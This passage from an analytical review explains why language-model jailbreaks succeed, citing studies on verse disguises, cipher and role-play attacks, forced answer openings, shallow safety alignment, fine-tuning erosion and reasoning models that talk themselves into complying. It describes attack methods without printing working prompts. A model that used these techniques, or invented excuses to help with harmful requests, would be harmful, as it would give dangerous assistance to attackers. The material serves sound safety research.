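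Shida and colleagues take their results as support for mismatched generalization, but they also suggest that several tasks at once overload the model's reasoning about safety. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. Training on combinations of tasks should help if the combination was merely unfamiliar, but an overloaded model might fail even on a combination it had been trained on.

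The broader point about combinations has better support from *Jailbroken*, where combined attacks were the strongest on both GPT-4 and Claude. It also follows from simple counting. With *n* techniques, the number of ways to combine two or more of them is

2ⁿ − *n* − 1.

That gives 1,013 combinations for 10 techniques and more than a million for 20. No developer could collect good examples of them all, so a model has to learn from some combinations to refuse the rest. The count doesn't show that models fail to generalize this way.

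### Requests in verse

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of jailbreaking by a change in style. The researchers wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending in a harmful instruction, and sent each poem once to 25 models from nine companies. The poems jailbroke the models 62 percent of the time on average.

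Their second test is better evidence about style because it compares the same requests in prose and verse. They had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful requests from an MLCommons benchmark into verse, telling it to keep each request's purpose and not to improve on the harmful content. The success rate rose from 8 percent in prose to 43 percent in verse.

The Indian Express reports that poetry jailbroke 31 systems, six more than the paper lists. The larger number probably comes from the same group's follow-up, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), which tested 31 mostly newer models. Instead of verse, the follow-up disguised requests in five other literary or scholarly styles, including theological debate and stream of consciousness, and asked the model to interpret the text. About 4 percent of the original requests succeeded, compared with about 55 percent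 of the disguised ones. Because the model also had to interpret the text, this result doesn't separate the effect of distribution shift from that of competing objectives.

The effect of verse varied widely between companies' models. On average, the success rate rose by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models, 57 for Google's, 7 for OpenAI's and 3 for Anthropic's. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the requests succeeded slightly less often in verse than in prose.

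Bisconti and colleagues wrote the poems for their study, so none of these models could have trained on them. An unfamiliar form isn't enough to explain why some models complied, because several others refused nearly all the requests in verse. The researchers used each company's default settings, so filters may account for some of the difference. Filters are a less likely explanation for gpt-oss-120b's resistance, because anyone can run that model without OpenAI's filters. Poems jailbroke it 9 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. Some small models may also have resisted because they couldn't work out what the poem was asking for.

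Five models appear under the same name in both studies. The table gives the attack success rates in percent:

| Model | Prose | Verse | Five other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 25.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.8 | 8.9 | 55.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9 | 23.3 | 59.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1 | 43.4 | 63.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5 | 49.6 | 61.5 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b resisted jailbreaks in verse well but were much less resistant to the other styles. So a model that passes a test with one unfamiliar style may still be vulnerable to another.

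Part of that increase may come from the scoring. In the follow-up, three language models judged each reply without seeing the original request, and were told to count it as unsafe if they were unsure. A long interpretation of a strange text leaves more room for doubt than a short refusal. The poetry study has weaknesses too. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the verse, was one of the three judges and was also one of the models tested, though people checked a sample of the labels. Bisconti and colleagues also didn't isolate which feature of poetry weakens refusals. The study had not yet been peer-reviewed as of December 2025, according to *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025).

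### Rival explanation or mechanism?

Distribution shift is a rival to the claim that a developer did too little safety training, if "too little" means too few examples. A model can be trained to refuse a huge number of plainly worded harmful requests and still answer one written in verse. But if the training covered too narrow a range of requests, distribution shift is how that narrowness causes failures. The developer chose the safety data, so the fact that an attack was unlike the data doesn't explain why the data included nothing like it.

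Passages in *Jailbroken* support both readings. Wei and colleagues warn that larger models may make the mismatch worse "if safety training is not suitably extended to broader domains", which implies that extending it would help. They also conclude that more data and scale cannot fix the weaknesses. Both could be true if broader training protects a model in each new area it covers but always leaves other areas uncovered.

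*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) has results that fit this picture. The researchers applied a method called AlphaSteer to a small Mistral model. AlphaSteer doesn't retrain the model. It learns from examples of jailbreaks how to adjust the model's internal activity while the model is answering. The researchers gave it examples of more and more attacks and measured how harmful the model's answers were, with lower scores meaning safer answers:

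| Attacks in the examples | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| GCG and AutoDAN | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 |
| GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 |
| All six attacks tested | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 |

An attack's score fell steeply once the examples included that attack, but hardly changed before then. Adding AutoDAN lowered GPTFuzzer's score only from 27.1 to 24.4, even though both attacks generate complete jailbreak texts automatically. Peng and colleagues had left open whether a defense trained on some strategies would stop another, and for this method and model it mostly did not. Safety training itself may generalize better, as CircuitBreaker did when it reduced the success of all 13 attacks in Xu and colleagues' tests.

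Safety training against some jailbreaks can make a model more vulnerable to related ones. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with prompts that break off partway, which inclines the model to continue them. After safety training on three categories of these prompts, the model became more vulnerable to most of the categories left out of the training. The researchers infer that it had learned surface patterns instead of the general idea.

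If jailbreaks work because they differ from the requests in safety training, a developer may need to change the training method instead of collecting more forms of request. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, because rewording a harmful request changes the model's response even though the purpose stays the same. Its method pairs 100 direct requests with disguised versions made by PAIR, and trains the model to refuse both alike. The test uses 100 new requests disguised in the same way, so even a perfect result would show only that the model had learned to refuse harmful requests reworded by PAIR. A developer would still have to test it on other disguises, such as verse or ciphers.

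"Distribution shift" can become as empty an explanation as "weak safety training" if people call an input out-of-distribution only because the model failed on it. Supporting the explanation requires independent evidence of what the safety data contained, which developers rarely publish. Even when distribution shift does explain a failure, the extent to which it excuses the developer depends on what they could have known about the attack.

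### An unchanged public text

The jailbreak that FAR.AI copied and used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the clearest example of a public text reused unchanged. If DeepSeek's safety data contained nothing like it, distribution shift would explain why the model complied, but the shift would exist only because DeepSeek had left out a text that people were already using against its previous model.

If the safety training data did contain the jailbreak text, paired with many different requests, the input would be familiar and distribution shift couldn't explain the failure. The cause would have to be something else, such as later training that weakened the refusals. Distribution shift is therefore almost no excuse for the developer, provided the text was public in time to be included and there was some way to learn that it would work.

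Claude v1.3 shows that a developer could already stop popular role-play texts in 2023, though perhaps at the cost of refusing harmless role-play too.

Sometimes a company knows about an attack and doesn't block it. According to The Indian Express, the security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user said it was a test of the network's defenses. The trick still worked weeks after LayerX told Anthropic. Blocking it might also have stopped companies from testing their own networks. If that is why Anthropic didn't block it, the trick kept working because of a decision about which users to serve, not because of how the request was worded.

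### A new variant of a known kind

Developers can know about a kind of attack without having seen the next version of it. Wei and colleagues described ways to disguise letters, words and whole prompts in 2023, and a change of tense was enough to defeat GPT-4o's refusals in 2024. By the time the poetry study appeared in late 2025, developers had good reason to expect trouble from unusual wording, but they couldn't have trained on those particular poems.

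Distribution shift only partly excuses developers. It explains why a model might fail on some new variants, but a developer could have discovered the general weakness by holding a few styles out of training and testing on them. The wide differences between companies suggest that better results were possible. In the follow-up by Galisai and colleagues, disguised requests succeeded 9 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30 percent on GPT-5.4 and 73 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Filters may explain some of the gap, but unfamiliar wording alone can't easily explain a 73 percent success rate when a competitor's model received the same wording.

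The excuse that an attack was new also depends on how broadly we define a kind of attack. Verse was predictable if all unusual wording counts as one kind, but new if each literary style counts separately. The AlphaSteer results somewhat support the narrower definition, because examples of AutoDAN gave little protection against GPTFuzzer, a similar attack. A developer might therefore honestly but wrongly believe it had covered a kind of attack. A list of the kinds in the training data won't reveal this mistake, so it becomes more important to test with variants left out of training.

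New combinations of old jailbreak techniques are also a form of distribution shift. A developer can't be expected to try all 1,013 combinations of two or more techniques from a set of 10, but it can train on some combinations and test whether that helps with others.

### A kind nobody had foreseen

A developer is least to blame for distribution shift when nobody had thought of the kind of attack before training ended. Base64 may have been such a case for GPT-4. Wei and colleagues thought the safety data probably contained nothing so unnatural. If nobody at OpenAI had thought of the attack, the company could not have collected examples or known to test for it.

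A critic could still argue that the company should have trained the model on more varied requests, so that its refusals depended less on form. Some models refused requests in verse without having been trained on the poems, so refusals can sometimes carry over to a new style. But this doesn't establish how much variety would have been enough for an attack nobody had imagined, and failing to provide that variety is much weaker grounds for blame than leaving a known text out of training.

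The excuse also holds only for a limited time. Encoded requests were unforeseen when OpenAI trained GPT-4, but the technique had been published by the summer of 2023, and any developer that has trained a model since then could have included such requests in its training. Defenders of the argument from old attacks can therefore usually reply that the developer had been warned, unless the attack became public too late for training or had never worked on an earlier model.

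## Refusals outweighed by helpfulness or weakened by later training

Distribution shift cannot explain why an attack still works on a finished model if that attack appeared in the developer's safety data. The model's training to be helpful may have outweighed its training to refuse, the refusal may have depended on the first few words of the answer, or later training in another skill may have weakened the refusal. In all these cases the developer did the safety training, and more of the same training may not fix the problem.

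### When helpfulness and refusal conflict

All of a model's training affects every word it writes. Pretraining favors text that follows naturally from what came before, instruction tuning favors doing what the user asked, and safety training favors refusing some requests. These goals don't conflict for most requests, but an attacker can word a harmful request so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text very unnaturally. Wei and colleagues call this conflict "competing objectives".

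In one attack of this kind, the user tells the model to open its answer with a cheerful phrase. The instruction itself is harmless, and developers train models not to refuse harmless instructions. After the phrase, a refusal is unlikely because few texts on the web have an enthusiastic opening followed by a refusal. In another attack, the user sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal.

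Wei and colleagues tested whether the content of these instructions mattered. When they replaced the cheerful phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. When they reversed the style rules to tell the model to consider apologizing, none of the requests in their test set got a harmful answer. The altered prompts looked much like the originals, so an unfamiliar format can't easily explain why only the originals worked.

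They conclude that scaling up will not remove the conflict, because the conflict comes from what the training rewards. But a developer can resolve a particular conflict in favor of refusal, as Anthropic apparently did with role-play in Claude v1.3.

### Why a developer may accept some risk

A model often can't tell whether a request is malicious, so a developer has to decide how much doubt justifies a refusal. Let *p* be the probability that the user means harm, *b* the benefit of helping a legitimate user and *c* the cost of helping a malicious one. Answering is worthwhile on average if

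(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c*, or equivalently *p* < *b* ÷ (*b* + *c*).

If helping a malicious user does 19 times as much harm as helping a legitimate one does good, the model should refuse only when the chance of malice is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent. If 100 requests each have a 4 percent chance of being malicious, the model should answer them all, even though about four come from people who mean harm. An attacker needs only a cover story that brings the apparent risk below 5 percent.

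The rewards for helpful answers and for refusals have a similar effect to this formula, although developers don't program it into a model. More examples with the same rewards would teach the model to apply the same threshold more accurately.

DeepSeek's safety tests, in *DeepSeek-R1*, show how differently companies balance refusals against helpfulness. On the plain test questions, OpenAI's o1 declined 50.4 percent and gave unsafe answers to 9.0 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined only 3.6 percent and gave unsafe answers to 10.7 percent, so o1's additional refusals seem to have prevented few unsafe answers. With jailbreaks added, o1 declined 79.8 percent and gave unsafe answers to 12.1 percent, while Claude declined 21.9 percent and gave unsafe answers to 26.2 percent. A model that refuses less may therefore look almost as safe until someone tries to jailbreak it. DeepSeek presumes that o1's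 refusals came from strict controls outside the model, so the figures describe the two services better than they describe the companies' safety training.

A developer could test whether the cause is competing objectives or too little training by adding more examples of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, keeping the balance between them fixed. If the model had too few examples, it should improve on both kinds of request. If the objectives conflict, the developer would have to change the balance to reduce successful attacks, and the model would then refuse more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's repairs of GPT-3.5 Turbo showed some of this trade-off.

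### Refusals that depend on the first few words

The attack with the cheerful opening also exploits a weakness that Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call shallow safety alignment. They found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

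P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token).

Suppose safety training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The model will almost never begin a harmful answer, so it will look safe in ordinary tests. But if an attacker supplies the first token, the model will continue with a harmful answer 90 percent of the time.

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's safety-trained model, on 330 harmful instructions. It began 96.1 percent of its answers with one of two stock refusal phrases. The same model before safety training gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. A model without safety training can already continue a refusal, so safety training can get good results by teaching it only how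 to begin one.

To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the models token by token. They gave both models the same harmful answer, written in advance, and at each position looked at the probabilities that each model assigned to every possible next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ *p*(*w*) × log[*p*(*w*) ÷ *q*(*w*)],

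where *p*(*w*) is the safety-trained model's probability for token *w*, *q*(*w*) is the untrained model's, and the sum covers all tokens. The result is zero when the models agree completely and grows as they differ.

An invented example with only two possible tokens shows how the measure behaves. At the first position, the trained model gives a probability of 0.99 to a token that begins a refusal and 0.01 to one that begins an answer, while the untrained model gives 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 1.54. Thirty tokens later, the trained model gives each token 0.5, the untrained model gives 0.45 and 0.55, and the divergence is about 0.005. Qi and colleagues found that divergence in Llama and Google's Gemma was also much higher over the first few tokens than later.

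Training may fail to teach a model to stop after it has begun a harmful answer for two reasons. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse, so the data never shows the model how to recover. In reinforcement learning, a model that always begins with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so it never loses reward for one.

### Teaching a model to recover

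As a remedy, Qi and colleagues proposed training on exactly those unnatural examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to refuse from the start half the time, and to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. They also included ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its usefulness.

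The table gives attack success rates on the 330 instructions, in percent:

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Adding a GCG string | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Changing how randomly the model picks tokens | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The training also raised the divergence at later positions. In a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. The improvement was smallest against GCG, so the shallowness of refusals may only partly explain why GCG works.

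These results are some evidence against the claim that Llama had too little safety training. It almost never failed on direct requests, so training on more ordinary refusals could hardly have improved it there, yet it failed more than 40 percent of the time when given a few supplied tokens. Training on a small set of different examples then removed most of the weakness. However, the main comparison is only with the original model, and a copy trained on 256 ordinary refusals would have made a stronger test. If the problem is shallowness, that copy should remain almost as vulnerable to a supplied opening, and its divergence at later positions should change little.

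### What later work has changed

Safety training mainly changes the first tokens of a model's answer, which is surprising because developers already train on whole refusals. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. When a model trains on an example answer, each correct token's score is pushed up in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.9 for a surprising token with *p* = 0.1, but only 0.01 for a predictable one with *p* = 0.99. Even before safety training, a model can predict much of a refusal from its first few words, so it learns less from the later tokens.

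Their proof assumes that the model gives later tokens a probability close to 1. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions but leveled off at around 0.5, where training's push is still half its maximum. They treat this as a weaker form of the same effect, since the probability is split among many ways of wording a refusal. The mechanism probably explains why learning is strongest at the start, but the proof doesn't show how little learning remains for later tokens.

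*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that, under any common safety training method, early tokens receive stronger training signals because every later prediction depends on them. If either account is right, training on more ordinary refusals would mostly strengthen the beginning of the response again.

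Lyu and colleagues also show that deeper refusals are not enough. When they inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal and had the model continue, it could give harmful help even after a long stretch of refusing, because models tend to continue whatever text came last. They therefore trained a model to return to its refusal after such a passage at any position, which made it more resistant to this attack. The attack requires control over the model's answer. Anyone running an open-weight model has that control, but the finding matters less for chat services that don't let users write part of the reply.

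Some newer training methods produce a different pattern. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety and reports that divergence stays high throughout answers to safety-related requests and low in answers to general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the conversation before deciding whether to help, and the effect of safety training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision. These results suggest that shallowness comes from the usual training methods and isn't a fixed property of language models. But high divergence doesn't show that a model is safer, since a model trained to write everything in capital letters would also differ from its original at every position.

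*ShallowDefend* describes current safety training as "known to be shallow", but cites the 2024 work for this. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement on the leading closed models, because it requires a copy of the model from before safety training. The best sign that the weakness persists is FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026, where supplying the opening of the answer nearly always worked.

### When harmless training weakens refusals

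Safety training may also work at first and then lose its effect when the developer trains the model in something else. The direct way to detect this is to compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. If the model refuses before a stage of capability training and complies after it, the safety training was sufficient until the later stage undid it. If the model complies at both points, the safety training was already insufficient before the later stage.

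Qi had reported in 2023, with other colleagues, that harmless fine-tuning could weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues measured the effect again in 2024. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Gemma model on three harmless tasks and then gave them plainly harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that drew harmful answers, in percent:

| Harmless task | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
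|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing conversations | 1.5 | 23.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Writing database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| School mathematics | 1.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Erosion was therefore serious for one model on two tasks and slight in the other cases. When Qi and colleagues penalized large changes to the first five tokens, Llama's rate after the summarizing task was 3.2 percent instead of 23.4, and its summaries were nearly as good. This result links erosion to shallow alignment, because refusals that depend on a few tokens are easy to damage by accident.

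### Reasoning training

Cisco suspected in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training had made the model easy to jailbreak. Studies have since compared smaller models before and after reasoning training.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave 313 plainly harmful requests to open-weight reasoning models and to the models they were built from. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 percent of the requests, while the reasoning models did so for 60 to 95 percent. The judge counted any answer with at least one useful detail as harmful. A stricter judge would have produced lower rates, but both groups were judged the same way.

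The reasoning models could still recognize harm. When asked whether the requests were safe, they correctly labeled 95 to 99 percent of them unsafe. But their reasoning often included an unfounded justification for answering, such as that a user who wanted to steal credit card data was a security professional. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model produces the justification that an attacker would otherwise have to write. It accounted for 20 to 60 percent of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

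They tested whether the excuses caused the compliance or merely accompanied it. In 102 hand-checked cases, they measured internal signals associated with compliance and with perceived harm. Adding an excuse raised the compliance signal and lowered the harm signal, while a replacement sentence without an excuse hardly changed either. Artificially raising the harm signal brought back refusals. This is good evidence that the model still had the knowledge it needed to refuse but didn't act on it.

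The repair took very little data. One of the models, s1.1-7B, comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and learned to reason from about 1,000 worked problems. Yong and Bach repeated that training with 50 added examples of reasoning about harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent:

| Test | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 80.2 | 4.9 |
| Past tense | 88.6 | 16.8 |
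| Supplied opening | 92.1 | 14.6 |
| Varied jailbreaks from another collection | 90.7 | 19.7 |

The first row reasonably supports the weak safety training explanation, since the model's reasoning training lacked safety examples and adding 50 nearly solved the problem. Those examples contained no jailbreaks, yet they helped against all the jailbreaks tested, including the supplied opening. Training a model to reason about requests may therefore have a deeper effect than training it on stock refusals.

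Adding more of these examples helped little. On a Llama model, the varied jailbreaks succeeded 24.6 percent of the time after training with 50 examples and 21.4 percent with the full set of about 1,000. Another training method, RECAP, brought the rate down to 11.3 percent. Yong and Bach conclude that the safety data needs to include adversarial requests as well as plain ones.

### The safety tax

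If erosion is so cheap to repair, a developer might seem careless not to repair it. But repairing it can damage the reasoning that the developer has just paid for. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this cost on s1.1-32B, a larger relative of the model that Yong and Bach repaired. They gave it 1,000 safety examples after its reasoning training, in one of two forms. The figures are percentages, and accuracy is the average of three tests of mathematics and science:

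| Version | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.8 |
| s1.1 after reasoning training | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| s1.1 with short refusals | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| s1.1 with refusals after long reasoning | 30.8 | 56.3 |

Training on the short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then reasoned worse than it had before learning to reason. Each of these examples contained the same brief thought before the refusal, so the model may have learned to think briefly about everything. Training on the longer examples lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but almost a third of the answers were still harmful.

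The contrast in safety is probably exaggerated. The short refusals and the test questions both came from BeaverTails, which gave the version with short refusals an advantage. The test also counts some trivial answers as harmful. One of the examples Huang and colleagues print is a request for a Spanish swear word.

Huang and colleagues call the trade-off apparently unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Yong and Bach avoided it by mixing the two kinds of training, and their model, s1.1-7B, kept its scores in mathematics and science. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has a reasoning model generate its own safety examples and reports favorable combinations of safety and reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews other approaches, including one that protects the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training.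 The loss of reasoning ability thus depends heavily on the method, and a developer whose method causes a large loss may stop safety training early to preserve performance.

### Reasoning training without erosion

Some reasoning training seems to leave refusals intact. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen models remained as safe as before or became safer on five sets of harmful requests after reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming that rewarded only answers a program could check. A penalty kept the models close to their earlier behavior, and Cho and colleagues stopped their own training runs early.

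They also prove that safety stays constant if success on the task and safety are statistically independent. The proof treats each request separately, so training on algebra has no effect on answers about explosives unless the reward covers them too. A real model uses the same parameters for both, and safety erodes when training on one changes the other. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof, but their test sets consist mainly of direct requests and provide little evidence about jailbreaks.

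Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking even in two models they list as trained only by reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict this result. One of them, Nvidia's Nemotron, was built on a model that had already learned to reason by imitating R1's answers, so its refusals may have weakened at that earlier stage. The other, UniReason, is a more serious counterexample. The type of training alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model keeps its refusals.

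Reasoning during an answer can even help a model resist jailbreaks. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with its reasoning mode off and on. Jailbreaks were less effective with reasoning on, scoring 25.0 percent compared with 34.4 percent with it off, while plain harmful requests scored about the same in both modes. This comparison shows the effect of using reasoning, not of training for it, but it is evidence against the idea that reasoning always leads a model to excuse harmful requests.

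### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

The most cited evidence that reasoning training weakens a large model comes from *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, whose summary gives R1 an average attack success rate "30.4% higher" than V3's. The paper's results show that this must mean percentage points, not a relative increase. Averaged over four categories of harm and two languages, the rate is 11.1 percent for V3 and 42.3 percent for R1, nearly four times as high. The main text gives the difference as 31.25 points, and the paper doesn't explain why the summary has 30.4.

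That average covers plain requests. When the researchers added jailbreaks, R1 did slightly better than V3. DeepSeek's own tests, without its external safeguards, found the opposite. The table gives unsafe answers in percent, with averages calculated from the published results:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test, plain requests in Chinese | 9.3 | 22.5 |
| Independent test, plain requests in English | 12.9 | 62.2 |
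| Independent test, jailbreaks | 96.6 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek's test, plain requests | 17.6 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek's test, jailbreaks | 36.4 | 85.9 |

R1 gave more unsafe answers to plain requests in both studies, though most of the 31-point gap comes from English. The independent test, like Huawei's, defines safety broadly, including violations of "core socialist values" and commercial misconduct. In the independent jailbreak test, V3 failed almost every time, so R1 had little room to do worse. DeepSeek's jailbreaks succeeded less often against V3, so they could reveal a difference between the models.

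Neither study shows that later training weakened a model's refusals. V3 and R1 were trained separately from the same pretrained model, so R1 never had V3's refusals, although Huang and colleagues give the step from V3 to R1 as an example of reasoning training. R1 could have become less safe because reasoning training weakened whatever refusals it had, because its own safety training came late and was brief, or, as the independent researchers suspect, because its visible reasoning contained unsafe material.

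DeepSeek could find out which by running its jailbreak tests on five versions of the model, from an early one trained purely by reinforcement learning to the finished R1. *DeepSeek-R1* already reports programming scores for all five. The jailbreak results would show whether R1 ever refused reliably and, if so, at what stage it stopped.

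## Capability gains and their opposite effects

If DeepSeek ran its jailbreaks on all five versions of R1, it would have to account for the later versions being better at chemistry and programming. A later version could give more harmful help because its refusals had weakened, or simply because it knew more. A more capable model may understand attacks that its predecessor could not follow and give the attacker better answers, both of which raise the measured success rate. It may also be better at recognizing tricks, which lowers the rate. The same model can therefore be easier to jailbreak with some attacks and safer against others.

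### Attacks that a weaker model cannot follow

In 2023, Wei and colleagues ran their attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as on the more capable GPT-4. They labeled each reply as a harmful answer, a refusal or unclear, which includes replies from a model that didn't understand the request. The table gives the results for three attacks on the same 32 requests, in percent:

| Attack | GPT-3.5: harmful | GPT-3.5: refused | GPT-3.5: unclear | GPT-4: harmful | GPT-4: refused | GPT-4: unclear |
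|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer in Base64 | 3 | 6 | 91 | 34 | 66 | 0 |
| AIM role-play | 97 | 3 | 0 | 75 | 19 | 6 |
| "Developer mode" role-play | 78 | 22 | 0 | 53 | 44 | 3 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from this attack mainly because it couldn't read the encoded requests. It gave a harmful answer to only one, refused 6 percent and misunderstood nearly all the rest. GPT-4 is a better model and didn't have that protection, so it gave harmful answers to 11 of the requests even though it refused two thirds of them.

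Role-play jailbreaks worked less well on GPT-4. Its greater capability may have helped it resist them, but its safety training had probably improved too, since OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5.

Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode Base64 won't detect a harmful request written in it, even if the model can decode the request.

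GPT-4 struggled with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. Its replies were unclear 62 percent of the time, and Wei and colleagues guessed that GPT-5 might manage the cipher. Newer models can read more ciphers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, on five of Anthropic's Claude models. Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Base64 and Morse code hardly affected the accuracy of the more capable models, though a few elaborate ciphers remained hard for all of them.

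The encoded questions were harmless, so they measured whether the models could read encoded text but not whether they would refuse harmful requests. The tests of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 found that static obfuscation has almost stopped working on Anthropic's later models. Attackers can exploit a model's ability to read ciphers, but developers can still prevent this with training or filters.

Longer inputs made possible another attack, many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with many invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's tests of the attack on o1-mini and o1-preview, which the company had not trained to resist it. The attack succeeded less than 5 percent of the time for harmful requests in their usual form and up to 25 percent of the time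 for requests in the past tense. The ability to accept long inputs evidently isn't enough to make a model easy to jailbreak.

Attackers may also be able to insert text into a reasoning model's reasoning, a weakness that ordinary models lack. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested this by asking a harmless question and placing a harmful one, with a short jailbreak, in the model's reasoning. The smallest model in each family resisted best. Like attacks that supply the opening of an answer, this one matters most for open-weight models.

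The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are generally easier to jailbreak. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* reports that the success rate of GCG, the attack that searches for character strings, rose from 33 percent on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 55 percent on one with 32 billion. Other researchers found preliminary signs of the opposite trend in the Qwen2.5 family. *JailBound* (2026) reports that medium-sized models were the most vulnerable in three families, including Qwen2.5.

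*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a full model with shortened versions that answer using only some of its layers. The full model was the most capable and the easiest to jailbreak with the GCG attack, but the researchers conclude that jailbreak success was largely unrelated to how much capability the shortened versions had lost.

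### Scoring answers by usefulness

A model that refuses as often as its predecessor can still be more dangerous when jailbroken, because its answers are better. Many tests would miss this difference. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that published success rates often included worthless answers. One paper claimed 43 percent success on GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

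Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 harmful requests with answers that people can check. A language model decides whether each reply is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing.

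Souly and colleagues had people rate 1,361 replies from four models to see which automated scorers matched the human ratings. A scorer that searched for stock refusal phrases overrated the replies by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.01.

An invented example shows how capability affects such a score. An older model complies with 50 percent of jailbroken requests, and its answers have an average usefulness of 0.3. A newer model has had the same safety training and also complies with 50 percent, but its answers average 0.9. The average scores are

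0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

The score has tripled even though the model refuses at least as often as before. A critic who sees only the two scores might conclude that the developer neglected safety training.

A judge that simply counts successes can mislead even more. Suppose an attack gets both an older and a newer model to comply half the time. Every answer from the older model has a usefulness of 0.3, every answer from the newer one has 0.9, and the judge counts an answer as a success only above 0.5. The attack success rate then goes from zero to 50 percent. The attack seems to have started working, but it got past the older model's refusals just as often, and the newer model is only better able to give a useful answer. A lenient judge that counts every non-refusal would give 50 percent both times, which would not show the increase in danger. Testers can avoid both mistakes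 by publishing the compliance rate and the usefulness of the answers separately.

### The jailbreak tax

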